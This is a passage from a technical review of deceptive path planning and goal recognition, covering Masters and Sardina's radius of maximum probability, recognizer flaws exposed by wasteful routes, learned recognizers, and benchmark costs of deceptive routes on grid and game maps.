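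An observer can use the same calculation to decide where to watch. Masters and Sardina give an example with goals L and R, which are a = 11 and b = 8 units from the start and c = 9 units from each other. The radius is 6 for L and 3 for R. For any pair of goals, the two radii add up to the distance between the goals. The best path completion is the same for both goals, here 5 units, because subtracting each goal's radius from its distance from the start gives (a + b − c) / 2 in both cases. After those 5 units of deceptive progress, an agent has 6 units left to walk without deception if it is going to L, but only 3 if it is going to R.

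This also quantifies the advantage of starting near the real goal. If the agent on the example map starts at (−6, 0), directly below the real goal, the radius falls from 6 to about 2.8. The agent can then cover about 5.2 of the 8 units before the recognizer settles on the real goal.

### Grids, railways and one-way streets

On a map made up of separate locations, the tipping point may not fall on any of them. On a railway, for example, it may fall between two stations. The closest deceptive station is then further from the real goal than the formula gives. In such cases, Masters and Sardina's planner moves back along the route towards the decoy until it finds an actual location.

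Grids have a similar problem because path costs increase in jumps. In the 2019 example, straight moves cost 1 and diagonal moves cost √2, and the calculated radius is 3.53. Along one shortest route between the goals, the distance from the real goal jumps from 3.41 to 4.82, so no cell on that route is exactly 3.53 away. On such maps, the formula gives only a lower bound. The agent still can't be deceptive inside the radius, but it may have to stop deceiving before it gets there.

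One-way links cause a more serious problem, because the formula assumes that a trip costs the same in both directions. The 2019 paper requires this for open ground, but the 2017 definition of a map allows one-way links. Suppose a junction is 9 units from the start and 1 unit from each of two goals. The street from the junction to the real goal is one-way, and the route back to the junction is 10 units long. The cost from the real goal to the decoy is then 11, and the formula gives a radius of (11 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 5.5. But the two goals tie at the junction, so the agent is still deceptive there, just 1 unit from the real goal. A planner working with city streets would need to check the places near the goal directly.

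### Where the decoy lies

Because a detour is never shorter than a direct route, the radius can't be less than zero or more than a, the distance from the start to the real goal. The table shows what happens on the example map when the decoy moves and the real goal stays at (−6, 8), 10 units from the start.

| Decoy | Start to decoy | Between goals | Radius | Best path completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
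| (6, 8), the original decoy | 10 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| (0, 10), straight ahead | 10 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| (−3, 4), halfway to the real goal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (−9, 16), roughly behind the real goal | 18.4 | 8.5 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| (−12, 16), directly behind the real goal | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| (6, −8), in the opposite direction | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The planner takes the minimum over all decoys, so an observer who adds candidate goals to the list either helps the deceiver or makes no difference, as long as the priors stay equal. For example, adding (0, 10) to a list that already contains the original decoy reduces the radius from 6 to 3.2.

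When the decoy is directly behind the real goal, the agent can deceive without taking a longer path. It walks straight to the real goal, and at every step it is also on the shortest route to the decoy. The two goals look equally likely the whole way, and the observer learns which is real only when she sees the agent stop. If the decoy is halfway to the real goal instead, the agent is deceptive only until it reaches the decoy, because the real goal becomes more likely as soon as it walks past.

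The decoy doesn't have to be exactly in line. With a decoy at (−9, 16), a straight path makes the real goal look more likely than the decoy from the first step. A slightly curved path, only about 3% longer, keeps the two equally likely until the agent is about 0.1 units from the real goal.

Deceiving the observer without lengthening the path depends on counting a tie as deceptive. Masters and Sardina count it because they treat hiding the real goal as enough. Price and colleagues object that an action is "essentially truthful" if it leaves the observer correctly believing that the real goal is one of several. Which view is more useful depends on what the observer does next. A tie protects the convoy completely if the assassin's controller has to be sure before she acts, but only half the time if she is willing to guess between two destinations.

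Requiring the decoy to be strictly ahead wouldn't change much on open ground. With the decoy at (−12, 16), an agent that strays to (−2, 4) is very slightly off the line, and the recognizer ranks the decoy first, but at a rate of 1 it gives the decoy a probability of only 0.509. This step and one where the decoy has a probability of 0.9975 both meet the definition of simulation, so they count the same toward extent and differ only in magnitude.

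Ramírez and Geffner's original formula can also break the tie when the goals lie along a line. If the passenger on London's Circle Line is going to King's Cross, the nearest of the three stations, she is deceptive under the single-observation formula but truthful under the original. A deceiver on a railway therefore needs to know which formula the observer uses.

With the decoy in the opposite direction, at (6, −8), the tipping point is the start. The agent can deceive the observer for as long as it likes by walking towards the decoy, or sideways along the line equally far from both goals, but neither brings it closer to the real goal than it was at the start. If the observer's list contains only these two destinations, every place that is closer is truthful, so no route allows deceptive progress.

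### What the limit depends on

Equal priors are built into the formula. Masters and Sardina note that a goal's radius grows or shrinks with its prior, and that the start may even fall inside it. With exponential scores, the effect is easy to calculate:

r = (c + a − b) / 2 + ln(P(real) / P(decoy)) / 2β

Here P(real) and P(decoy) are the priors and β is the rate parameter. On the example map, if the observer initially thinks the real goal is twice as likely as the decoy, a rate of 0.1 increases the radius from 6 to about 9.5. If she thinks it is three times as likely, the radius is about 11.5, and the agent starts inside it. At a rate of 1, the two-to-one prior increases the radius only to about 6.3. A deceiver who faces unequal priors must therefore estimate the rate parameter as well.

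The theorem also assumes that the observer sees every step. Suppose she last sees the agent at (3, 8), and then a hill blocks her view until the agent reaches the real goal. Based on that last sighting, she still considers the decoy much more likely, so the agent crosses the whole radius without revealing its goal. For an observer who relies on scattered cameras, where the cameras are may matter more than the radius.

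Both sides also need the same list of goals. If the real goal isn't on the observer's list, she can never rank it first. If the deceiver is wrong about her list, he may reveal the real goal. Suppose he counts on a decoy at (−12, 16) and walks straight to the real goal, but her list contains (6, 8) instead of the decoy. Every step after the start is then truthful, and he can't tell.

The radius applies to only one kind of recognizer. Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested routes against a recognizer that takes more account of earlier steps. On an 11 by 11 grid, it identified the real goal several steps before the last deceptive point on some routes. When the agent walked to the decoy and carried on, the real goal's probability rose as soon as the agent left the decoy. Xu and colleagues call the last deceptive point narrowly defined, partly because the planner calculates it from the real goal and a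 single decoy. That is a fair criticism of planning a whole route around one decoy, but the radius takes every decoy into account. Their result with the other recognizer is a more serious challenge, because it means an agent can follow the theorem exactly and still reveal its goal early.

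## Calculated cases: how loops and zigzags distort the observer's confidence

The radius of maximum probability shows which goal the observer ranks first, but not how sure she is. If she sends the assassin only when one destination reaches 95%, the deceiver wants a decoy to pass that mark and the real goal to stay below it. In their 2019 paper on rational and irrational agents, Masters and Sardina calculated how her confidence changes when the agent wastes effort. With two widely used recognizers, she often doesn't become less sure as the agent's behaviour fits every destination less well, although one would expect her to.

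### Waste that counts against every goal

Masters and Sardina use "rational" to mean only that an agent cares about cost. The observer can't measure waste against the real goal, because she doesn't know which goal is real. An agent can look inefficient with respect to most candidate goals because it is taking the best route to one of them.

Their example is a cook who may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is wasted effort for eggs or soup but makes sense for boiled potatoes. Heating the oven helps with none of the three, so it is wasteful whatever the cook intends. The same is true of the sequence of getting out the frying pan, peeling potatoes and then opening a can of soup.

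Masters and Sardina therefore call one sequence of observations O′ *strictly less rational* than another, O, if it makes the cheapest plan dearer for every candidate goal. It is *uniformly less rational* if it also adds the same amount, k, to each:

optc(s, O′, g) = optc(s, O, g) + k, with k > 0, for every goal g

Walking in a loop adds the same extra distance for every goal, and so does a zigzag that makes equal progress towards all of them. On the example map, an agent that reaches (3, 8) via the decoy walks about 4.5 units more than one that comes straight from the start, whichever goal it is heading for.

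### Why loops make the observer surer

Masters and Sardina placed three goals on a small grid. An agent starts along what looks like a shortest route to goal 1, reaches a location v, and then keeps looping back to v. The table gives the probability of goal 1 at each visit to v, under Ramírez and Geffner's formula with two settings of the rate parameter and under Vered and Kaminka's ratio formula.

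| Visit to v | Ramírez and Geffner, rate 0.1 | Ramírez and Geffner, rate 1 | Vered and Kaminka |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.4200 | 0.9693 | 0.4517 |
| 2nd | 0.4656 | 0.9842 | 0.4162 |
| 3rd | 0.4789 | 0.9842 | 0.4060 |
| 10th | 0.4820 | 0.9842 | 0.3929 |

Under Ramírez and Geffner's formula, each pointless loop makes the observer more confident that the agent is going to goal 1, because of the shape of the scoring curve. A goal's score is 1 / (1 + a), where a is e raised to the rate times the cost difference. The 1 in the denominator matters most when a is small, so it lowers the leading goal's score more than the other goals' scores.

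Suppose a is 1 for the leading goal and 4 for its rival. Their scores, 1/(1 + a), are 1/2 and 1/5, so the leader is 2.5 times as likely. Uniform waste multiplies both values of a by the same factor. If that factor is 10, the scores become 1/11 and 1/41, and the leader is about 3.7 times as likely. As the waste grows, the 1 added in each denominator becomes negligible and the ratio approaches 4. The observer's confidence in the leader therefore rises with every loop but never passes a fixed limit, which is 0.4820 for goal 1 at a rate of 0.1.

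Masters and Sardina proved that this happens for any uniformly wasteful behaviour, however slight. However, their proof assumes that the extra cost raises every goal's cost difference equally, which is false in the exceptional case where the observed route is the only optimal route to a goal. For example, when the agent sets off north towards goals L, M and R, a single loop removes M's small lead and leaves a three-way tie. The theorem always holds for the plain-cost formula.

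Looping raises the observer's confidence only slightly for the distance travelled. The published figures imply that each loop at v was about one and a half times as long as the direct trip to goal 1, yet nine loops raised that goal's probability by only six percentage points. The deceiver benefits more from the lack of any penalty for wasted distance, as the three routes to (3, 8) on the example map show. At a rate of 0.1, the decoy's probability there is about 0.59 for the direct route, 0.60 for the route via the decoy and 0.62 for the route via the real goal.

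The flaw is easy to fix by changing the score from 1 / (1 + a) to 1/a. Uniform waste then cancels out, and the probability of goal 1 stays at 0.4820 on every visit. Ideally, though, the probability would change after the observer watches someone walk in nine circles.

### Why the ratio formula favours distant goals

Vered and Kaminka designed their recognizer for continuous movement, where observations arrive one at a time. It scores a goal by dividing the optimal cost by the optimal cost through the observations:

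score for g = optc(s, g) / optc(s, O, g)

If an agent is perfectly efficient, its goal scores 1. Vered and Kaminka chose the ratio because an earlier study had found that it matched human judgements better than two competing rules.

Waste reduces every goal's score, but it reduces a distant goal's score more slowly. If one goal is 10 units from the start and another is 40, then after the agent paces 20 units at the start, their scores are 10/30 and 40/60. The observer now rates the distant goal twice as likely, although the agent is still at the start. Masters and Sardina proved that enough uniform waste always makes the more distant of two goals rank higher. As waste grows without limit, the probabilities become proportional to the goals' distances from the start.

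In their grid, goal 1 is the farthest away. An agent that makes one loop and returns to its starting point raises the probability of goal 1 from 0.3333 to 0.3610, and a second loop raises it to 0.3700. Under Ramírez and Geffner's formula, the three goals remain equally probable.

This flaw helps a deceiver much more, because it can change which goal ranks first. Suppose the agent on the example map starts at (−6, 0), 8 units from the real goal and about 14.4 from the decoy. Against a recognizer that uses cost differences, the agent can't deceive within 2.8 units of the real goal. Against the ratio formula, it can pace back and forth for 7 units and then walk straight to the real goal. The decoy ranks first throughout the walk and still does on arrival, when it scores about 0.534 and the real goal about 0.533. The path is 15 units long instead of 8, so the cost of deception is about 88%.

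The same trick works with any decoy that is farther from the start than the real goal is. If a is the distance from the start to the real goal, b the distance to the decoy and c the distance between them, the deceiver needs to waste

W ≥ ac / (b − a) − a

so the required waste grows quickly when the two goals are almost equally far away. He also has to know that the observer uses only the ratio. Vered and Kaminka's *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (2017) adds a rule that discards goals the agent moves away from or past, so careless pacing could remove the decoy.

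The ratio also gives fairly even probabilities when the agent moves efficiently. On the first visit to v, the agent is on a shortest route to goal 1, yet goal 1 gets only 0.45. An observer waiting for 95% might never act, which suits any deceiver who only needs to arrive. Other designs have the opposite bias. Masters and Sardina point out that a 2016 recognizer by Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea, built to handle noisy and missing observations, penalises the most distant goal when the path is wasteful, so a deceiver facing it would want a nearby decoy.

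### Zigzags

In another case on the same grid, the agent passes through v and then wanders through four more locations, w, x, y and z. With a rate of 1, Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives goal 3 a probability of 0.98 at w. About six steps later, at y, it gives goal 1 a probability of more than 0.99. An observer who saw only one of these results would think it conclusive. Goal 2 leads between w and y, and goal 3 leads again at z, but each with a probability of only about 0.6.

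A deceiver can therefore cause several false alarms with one route. If the observer acts at 95% confidence, the deceiver can choose where she sends the assassin and roughly when. A lower rate would protect her from acting on such swings, but at a rate of 0.1 no goal reaches even 50% at any of the five locations, so she would have trouble acting on honest behaviour too.

### A rate that adjusts itself

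Masters and Sardina's repair uses the ratio to measure waste rather than to rank goals. Their rationality measure is the highest ratio that any candidate goal achieves:

RM = the maximum, over all goals g, of optc(s, g) / optc(s, O, g)

An agent on a shortest route to any candidate has a measure of 1. The measure falls only when the agent's behaviour is inefficient for every goal. The recognizer then uses it to set the rate:

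score for g = e^(−β × cost difference), where β = RM^γ

The designer chooses the exponent γ, a positive number. A larger γ makes confidence fall faster when the agent wastes effort. Ramírez and Geffner's formula required the designer to fix the rate in advance, but here the rate starts at 1 and adjusts automatically. Measuring waste needs one more optimal cost for each goal, which the observer can calculate beforehand.

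With an exponent of 2, goal 1 has a probability of 0.9842 when the looping agent first visits v. This falls to 0.5752 on the second visit, 0.4295 on the third and 0.3383 on the tenth, which is almost what it would be with no information. The zigzags also lose most of their effect.

| Location | Leading goal | Ramírez and Geffner, rate 1 | Self-adjusting rate | Value of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
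| v | 1 | 0.9694 | 0.9842 | 1 |
| w | 3 | 0.9835 | 0.6275 | 0.2262 |
| x | 2 | 0.6050 | 0.3886 | 0.1716 |
| y | 1 | 0.9951 | 0.6018 | 0.1526 |
| z | 3 | 0.6066 | 0.3637 | 0.0715 |

Masters and Sardina suggest that an observer could treat a low measure as a sign of possible deception and ask a person to look. She could also remember the measure and use it the next time she met the same agent.

### The repair against a deceiver

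In both tables, the same goal leads before and after the repair. Masters and Sardina proved that this is always true. Removing the 1 from the scoring formula doesn't change the order of the goals, and neither does changing a rate that applies to all of them. They present this agreement with the original formula as a strength. Against a deceiver, it means the observer's best guess is wrong in exactly the same places as before, so the last deceptive point and the radius of maximum probability don't move.

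The agent that visits the decoy and turns back shows how much is left to fix. At (3, 8), the most favourable explanation is still a trip to the decoy that takes 16 units instead of 10. The measure is therefore 10/16, or 0.625, and with an exponent of 2 the rate is about 0.39. The decoy's cost difference is still 6 units lower than the real goal's, which gives the decoy a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−0.39 × 6)) ≈ 0.91

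This is lower than the 0.9975 from a fixed rate of 1, but the observer would still be very confident in a place the agent has already left. A higher exponent lowers the figure to about 0.71 at 4 and 0.51 at 10, but the real goal never ranks first. It also makes her doubt honest people whose routes are slightly inefficient. If someone's trip is 10% longer than necessary, an exponent of 10 cuts the rate to 0.39, as low as the deceiver's rate with an exponent of 2.

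Timing is a bigger problem for an observer who acts at 95%. While the agent walks directly to the decoy, its route is efficient for a candidate goal, so the measure stays at 1 and the repair has no effect. The decoy still passes 95% after about 3.4 units, well before the agent turns back. When the agent later crosses to the real goal, the earlier detour keeps the rate at about 0.21 from the midpoint onwards. The real goal's probability is only 0.92 even on arrival, so the observer never acts on it. With a fixed rate of 1, it would have passed 95% about 4.5 units before arrival.

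Masters and Sardina leave open how to restore the observer's confidence once an erratic agent seems to be "back on track". The observer could forget old behaviour after a while, but a deceiver could exploit that by waiting until the observer had forgotten the detour.

Some deceptive routes never lower the measure. For example, an agent whose decoy lies directly behind its real goal walks a shortest route to both, so it looks perfectly rational until it stops. A small detour lowers the measure only slightly. On the looping grid, 10% extra distance would reduce goal 1's probability from 0.984 to about 0.97. Other causes of waste also lower the measure, so whether to suspect deception has to be a separate judgement.

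Masters and Sardina also state a stronger theorem, which is wrong as stated, that strictly less rational observations always bring the probabilities of any two distinguishable goals closer together. On the example map, the two goals are equally likely when an agent is halfway up the centre line. An agent that has turned back from the decoy has a higher-cost trip to either goal, but the gap between their probabilities is about 0.82. The proof sketch accounts for the lower rate but not for the change in cost differences. Even when the waste is uniform, only the leading goal's advantage is certain to shrink. In the looping example, the gap between the probabilities of goals 2 and 3 grows from 0.015 to 0.156 on the second visit.

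The expanded journal version, *Expecting the unexpected* (2021), shows that with the new scoring formula, single-observation recognition produces the same probabilities on maps as methods that need more computation. Masters and Sardina had previously claimed only that it ranked goals in the same order. For a fixed rate, an observer can therefore store exact probabilities for every location in advance. The self-adjusting rate also requires the distance the agent has walked, because the agent's current position doesn't show whether it took a detour.

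### Learning how agents actually move

A recognizer with a self-adjusting rate still compares every agent's path with the shortest route. Several recognizers from 2026 instead use examples of real or simulated behaviour, so an agent's inefficient habits can be evidence about its goal.

In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) describe someone who may be walking to a grocery to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Going east first is an efficient start to either trip. But this person usually reaches the grocery by way of a park to the north, so an eastward start suggests work. GRAIL learns a separate model of behaviour for each goal from recorded trips, then picks the goal whose model best predicts the observed actions.

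Three versions were compared on a 9 by 9 grid with GRAQL, a recognizer that learns efficient behaviour for each goal by trial and error. In a test modelled on the grocery example, all three identified the goal perfectly after seeing 20% to 40% of the route. GRAQL was effectively guessing, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy where 1 is perfect) of about 0.3 to 0.5.

In another test, the agent turned around and back before every action without changing its path, which adds waste much as looping does. With six goals and 30% of the route visible, GRAQL scored 0.57 on these wasteful agents and 0.87 on efficient ones. The simplest version of GRAIL, which copies the recorded actions, scored 0.84 on the wasteful agents and 0.79 on the efficient ones. Learning an agent's habits helps when those habits are stable, but the test routes here came from the same artificial process as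 the training routes, with only seven training examples per goal.

A deceiver who knows what the recognizer has learned can use that knowledge to mislead it. In the grocery example, he could walk east first on his way to the grocery, which takes no longer than going through the park. On that stretch, a recognizer based on efficiency would rate the two destinations equally likely, while one that had learned his habit would rate the workplace more likely. Against the second recognizer, simulation would add no distance to his route.

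In *WoRD*, Anschel and Keren (2026) aim to stop the observer from committing to a goal too early. Their recognizer uses a neural network trained on recorded movement to generate plausible complete routes to each candidate goal. It steers these routes towards the observed movement, then uses Bayes' rule to compare how well they fit. On a roundabout, where cars bound for different exits follow the same arc, the probabilities should stay spread across the exits until a car begins to leave.

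One of their measures suits this problem well. It is the share of moments at which a recognizer assigns a probability of at least 0.92 to a wrong destination. The table compares WoRD with a standard neural classifier on recordings of real traffic, using locations that were not in the training data for either.

| Recordings | WoRD: confident and wrong | Classifier: confident and wrong | WoRD: right goal ranked first | Classifier: right goal ranked first |
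|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at roundabouts | 14.1% | 48.4% | 71.3% | 63.4% |
| Pedestrians at intersections | 17.0% | 51.2% | 65.7% | 57.1% |

The classifier was confidently wrong roughly half the time, even with ordinary road users. WoRD did much better, but Anschel and Keren assume that the agent's movements don't depend on whether anyone is watching. A pedestrian who deliberately imitated people heading for a different exit would fit the learned pattern for that exit. WoRD's caution should help more against dissimulation, where the observer is right to be undecided.

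Similar changes are under way for tasks other than navigation. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) deals with goals that break down into subtasks. The yes-or-no method it replaces requires every observed action to fit the goal, so if a cook chops an onion and then picks up a plate, the method rules out soup. The new method assigns probabilities instead, so a stray action doesn't rule out a goal. As with Ramírez and Geffner's move from filtering goals to grading them, this gives a deceiver room to include misleading actions.

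*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) notes that recognizers designed to tolerate inefficient behaviour still don't adapt over repeated encounters with an adversary. If the same agent visited the decoy and turned back every day, the recognizer would still rate the decoy as the more likely goal each time unless someone retrained it.

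## Trials on maps: what deception costs in distance

The radius of maximum probability limits how close to its goal an agent can get before the deception ends, but how much farther the agent has to walk to reach that limit depends on the map. In 2017, Masters and Sardina measured the extra distance for four strategies on maps from computer games.

### Four strategies

All four begin the same way. The planner picks the decoy that gives the smallest radius and finds the tipping point on a shortest route between that decoy and the real goal. The agent passes through the tipping point and takes a shortest route from there to the real goal. Only the first part of the journey differs:

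- Decoy-first: the agent takes a shortest route to the decoy, then turns towards the real goal and reaches the tipping point on the way.
- Direct: the agent takes a shortest route from the start to the tipping point.
- Biased: the agent also heads for the tipping point, but the planner tilts the search towards the decoy's side. A* ranks partial paths by the distance covered plus an estimate of the distance left. Wherever the real goal seems nearer than the decoy, the planner multiplies that estimate by a constant greater than 1, so the search puts off exploring those places.
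- Pruned: the planner deletes every truthful location from the search and finds the shortest route to the tipping point through what remains.

On the example map, the direct and pruned routes are identical, because both run straight up the centre line. They differ if the agent starts at (−6, 0), directly below the real goal. The tipping point is then at about (−3.2, 8), and the straight walk to it is truthful at every step in between, because the line of ties bends around the nearer goal. The pruned route follows the bend, which makes the whole stretch deceptive and adds less than 0.1 units to a journey of about 11.3.

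The biased search wouldn't help here, because it compares the distances to the two goals without first subtracting the distances from the start, which the recognizer does subtract. On the way from (−6, 0) to the tipping point, the real goal is always nearer than the decoy, so the planner penalises deceptive and truthful places alike.

### Fifty problems on two game maps

Masters and Sardina took 50 problems from the Moving-AI collection and added three candidate goals to each at random locations. They generated a shortest path and one path for each strategy, then cut off every path at the radius. At six checkpoints along the remaining part, they ran Ramírez and Geffner's recognizer and counted the paths that were still deceptive.

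| Strategy | Mean cost | Extra distance | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | – | 78 | 68 | 40 | 32 | 22 | 12 |
| Decoy-first | 375.2 | 74% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Direct | 245.2 | 14% | 92 | 88 | 76 | 72 | 62 | 74 |
| Biased | 245.6 | 14% | 90 | 90 | 72 | 66 | 68 | 70 |
| Pruned | 248.7 | 15% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

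The last six columns give the percentage of paths that were deceptive at each checkpoint. The costs cover the whole journey, including the part after the radius.

The pruned paths were deceptive at every checkpoint and only 1.4% longer than the direct ones. Masters and Sardina took this as evidence against the common idea that a deceptive path has to wander. Their pruned path is the shortest one that stays deceptive up to the chosen tipping point.

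Direct paths were less reliable. The share that was deceptive fell to 62% and then rose to 74% just before the radius, so some paths revealed the real goal and then hid it again. The biased search did no better. The two strategies never differed by more than three paths, which is six percentage points in a trial of this size.

Two fifths of the shortest paths were still deceptive halfway to the radius, because the best route to the real goal was also a plausible route to another candidate goal. The direct strategy's 76% at that checkpoint is therefore a gain of 36 points over the shortest paths.

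The two rows of 100s follow from how the paths were built, so they confirm only that the programs worked. The pruned planner removes the places where the recognizer would rank the real goal first, and the trial then checked its paths with practically the same recognizer. On the decoy-first path, each step towards the decoy shortens the distance to it by the full length of the step. No step can shorten the distance to the real goal by more than that, so the real goal never ranks above the decoy. The trial's findings are the distances and the results for the direct and biased paths.

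The checkpoints also stop at the radius, and Masters and Sardina don't report how far the agents still had to walk from there. On the example map, the remaining distance is 6 units out of 14, so a path can score 100% at every checkpoint and still reveal its goal for more than 40% of its length.

A tie counts as deceptive, which especially favors the pruned paths. The shortest route that avoids the region where the real goal is the most likely tends to run along that region's border, where the real goal and the leading decoy are almost equally likely. An agent that goes to the decoy first makes the wrong goal look much more likely than the real one, but both strategies get the same score in the table.

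Planning the pruned paths took about 700 times as long as planning the direct ones, because the program calculated the recognizer's probabilities at each location during the search. A deceiver who knows the terrain can shorten the search by preparing the heatmap in advance.

The figure of 14% or 15% shouldn't be carried over to other maps. Xu and colleagues ran the same four strategies on an 11 by 11 grid with a single decoy, where the shortest path had a length of 8.24. The decoy-first route had a length of 15.66, or 90% more, and the other three had a length of 13.07, or 59% more. The planner in the 2017 trial had three decoys to choose from, so one was more likely to lie roughly behind the real goal, where deception adds little distance. The biased search did work on the 11 by 11 grid. It was deceptive at all five checkpoints and took 3.8 milliseconds to plan, compared with 66 for the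 pruned search, but this was only one layout.

### Diminishing returns

All four strategies go as far as the tipping point, so their costs are the price of the maximum. A deceiver who is content with a little less can pay a lot less. Suppose an agent on the example map starts at (0, 0), climbs the centre line to height h and then walks straight to the real goal at (−6, 8). The deception ends where it leaves the line, and the two quantities that matter are:

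total distance = h + √(36 + (8 − h)²)

path completion at the last deceptive point = 10 − √(36 + (8 − h)²)

| Route | Total distance | Cost of deception | Path completion | Distance left in plain view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal (h = 0) | 10 | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| Leave the line at h = 4 | 11.21 | 12% | 2.79 | 7.21 |
| Leave the line at h = 6 | 12.32 | 23% | 3.68 | 6.32 |
| Leave the line at h = 8 | 14 | 40% | 4 | 6 |
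| By way of the decoy | 22 | 120% | 4 | 6 |

The first 4 units of height add 1.21 units to the journey and gain 2.79 units of path completion. The next 4 add 2.79 and gain only 1.21. Each unit climbed is part progress towards the real goal and part detour, and the share that is progress shrinks as the direction of the goal turns away from straight up. At the start, the goal is 37 degrees to the left of straight up, so a unit climbed brings the agent about 0.8 units closer. At a height of 6, it brings the agent about 0.3 units closer. At a height of 8, the goal is directly to the agent's left, so climbing further brings it no closer.

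Up to a height of about 4.5, each extra unit of walking shortens the exposed stretch by more than one unit, and beyond that by less. At that height, the path is 15% longer and gives about three quarters of the maximum path completion.

Going by way of the decoy adds another 8 units and doesn't move the last deceptive point, but it increases the magnitude of the deception. That could be worth the extra distance if the observer sends the assassin as soon as one destination reaches 95% probability, though the agent needn't go all the way to the decoy. At a rate of 1, the decoy's probability passes 95% after about 3.4 units. If the agent turns there and heads straight for the real goal, it walks about 13 units in total, 30% more than the shortest path, and the observer has already sent the assassin to the wrong place.

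### Planning within a budget

The 2017 strategies have no setting for how much distance the agent can spare. The magnitude-based planner that Xu and colleagues published in January 2020 has one. It treats the route as an optimisation problem over the links of the map:

maximise Σ (1 + mₖ) · cₖ · xₖ, subject to Σ cₖ · xₖ ≤ R

Here cₖ is the length of link k, mₖ is the magnitude of deception at the place where the link ends, and R is the distance budget. The unknown xₖ is 1 if the route uses the link and 0 otherwise. Further constraints make the agent leave every intermediate place as often as it enters it. This is a mixed-integer program, a problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and Xu and colleagues used a commercial solver.

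The budget is an upper limit, and the formula doesn't reward staying below it. For simulation, the magnitude lies between −1 and 1, so 1 + mₖ is never negative and extra walking never lowers the total. The planner therefore adds loops when it has budget to spare. Xu and colleagues present this as useful for an agent with time to spare, and they include a procedure for ordering the looping links so that the agent can walk them. A deceiver who wants to save fuel has to set a tight budget.

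The printed constraints also seem to have a gap. They allow a loop that doesn't touch the route, so a solution could score points for circling the decoy on links the agent never reaches. An extra constraint would rule this out, and the program may have contained one.

On the 11 by 11 grid, the simulating and combined routes used the full budget of 13.07 and were deceptive at every checkpoint, as was the pruned route of the same length. The dissimulating route was 11.07 long, 34% longer than the shortest path, but was no longer deceptive at the 75% checkpoint. So the optimisation had no advantage over pruning in this case, and it took 2 to 13 times as much time.

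The tests on game maps are more favourable, and in one respect they are better evidence than the 2017 trial, because the recognizer that judged the routes was different from the observer the planner assumed. The planner assumed an observer who uses the single-observation formula, but the recognizer took more account of earlier steps. Xu and colleagues gave their planner the same distance as the direct strategy and scored the recognizer by its F-measure, which is lower when deception is better. On shortest paths, the recognizer's F-measure passed 0.8 by the second of five stages. The combined routes deceived it better than the pruned ones with two, three, four and five candidate goals. With two goals, simulating routes also did better than pruned ones, and with more goals they did about as well.

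The recognizer's score against dissimulating routes fell from about 0.8 with two goals to below 0.5 with five. Some of that drop would happen with any route, because each added goal makes a random guess less likely to be right.

Computing time is the method's main weakness. In a follow-up later that month, Xu and colleagues used larger game maps, one of which had 8,895 locations and 66,783 links. Computing the magnitudes took about two and a half hours on average, and each route then took another 26 to 43 seconds. To reduce this time, they shrink the map by merging square blocks of cells, plan a deceptive route on the smaller map, and transfer its turning points to a sparse network built around the corners of obstacles on the full map. The planner then optimises again on that network. The table shows how this affected simulation over 50 problems with two decoys each, judged by Ramírez and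 Geffner's recognizer.

| Cells merged | Time for magnitudes (s) | Time per route (s) | Deceptive at 50% | Deceptive at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,038 | 43.1 | 96% | 86% |
| 2 by 2 | 1,112 | 9.9 | 92% | 80% |
| 4 by 4 | 50 | 12.1 | 84% | 62% |
| 8 by 8 | 3 | 7.9 | 70% | 52% |

Merging cells in blocks of four seems a reasonable trade-off, but blocks of 64 lose much of the deception. The two and a half hours were probably avoidable, though. They come to about a second per location, which suggests that the program planned separate paths from each location instead of searching outwards once from each goal.

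Even on the full map, 14% of the simulating routes were truthful at the last checkpoint. The planner maximises a total, so its route can include a few truthful steps if the rest makes up for them. An observer who acts quickly needs only one such step. The follow-up doesn't report route lengths, so it adds nothing to the distance figures.

### Planning a few steps at a time

A planner that fixes the whole route in advance has to start again if a road closes or the deceiver picks a new decoy. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, which appeared in September 2026, avoids this by looking only a few steps ahead. The agent lists every short sequence of moves open to it, gives each a cost, and picks one at random, with cheaper sequences more likely:

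P(sequence) = e^(−λ × cost) / Σ e^(−λ × cost), summed over all the sequences

The planner carries out some or all of the chosen moves and then repeats the process. A higher λ makes the choice less random. With four possible moves and a horizon of three steps, the planner has only 64 sequences to compare. Unlike planners based on reinforcement learning, it needs no training.

To simulate pursuit of a decoy, the agent lowers a sequence's cost for progress towards the real goal and for progress towards the decoy, and a schedule shifts the weight between the two. The main tests used a 375 by 375 grid and 500 runs for each schedule. In the simplest schedule, the agent heads for the real goal for 40 steps, the decoy for the next 300, and then the real goal again. The first 40 steps could reveal the real goal to an observer who acts early. Other schedules phase the deception in or out over 100 steps.

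To dissimulate, the agent is penalized for any difference between its distances to the two goals, so it moves toward the line where they are equal. This works against the cost-based recognizer only if the agent starts no closer to the decoy than to the real goal. Suppose it starts at (6, 0) on the example map, directly below the decoy, and walks to (0, 4). It is now 7.2 units from both goals, but it has come 7.2 units closer to the real goal and only 0.8 units closer to the decoy, so the recognizer ranks the real goal first by a wide margin.

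The tests couldn't have revealed this problem because none of them included a recognizer. The planner assumes a passive observer who expects agents to take optimal paths, and the results are mostly plots of the agents' paths. The only numerical score compares the agent's heading with the directions of the two goals. (The printed formula gives positive values for an agent heading towards the decoy, but these values are negative in the text, so one of the two has the wrong sign.) All 500 scored routes leaned towards the decoy, so the agents moved as intended, but this doesn't show that they would have fooled an observer.

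Because the planner looks only three steps ahead, it may miss better routes. On one small grid with one decoy, its routes came close to the one found by a 2022 method by Savas, Verginis and Topcu, which optimises the whole journey at once. They followed that route closely with λ at 12 and scattered around it with λ at 4. A map with dead ends would be a harder test.

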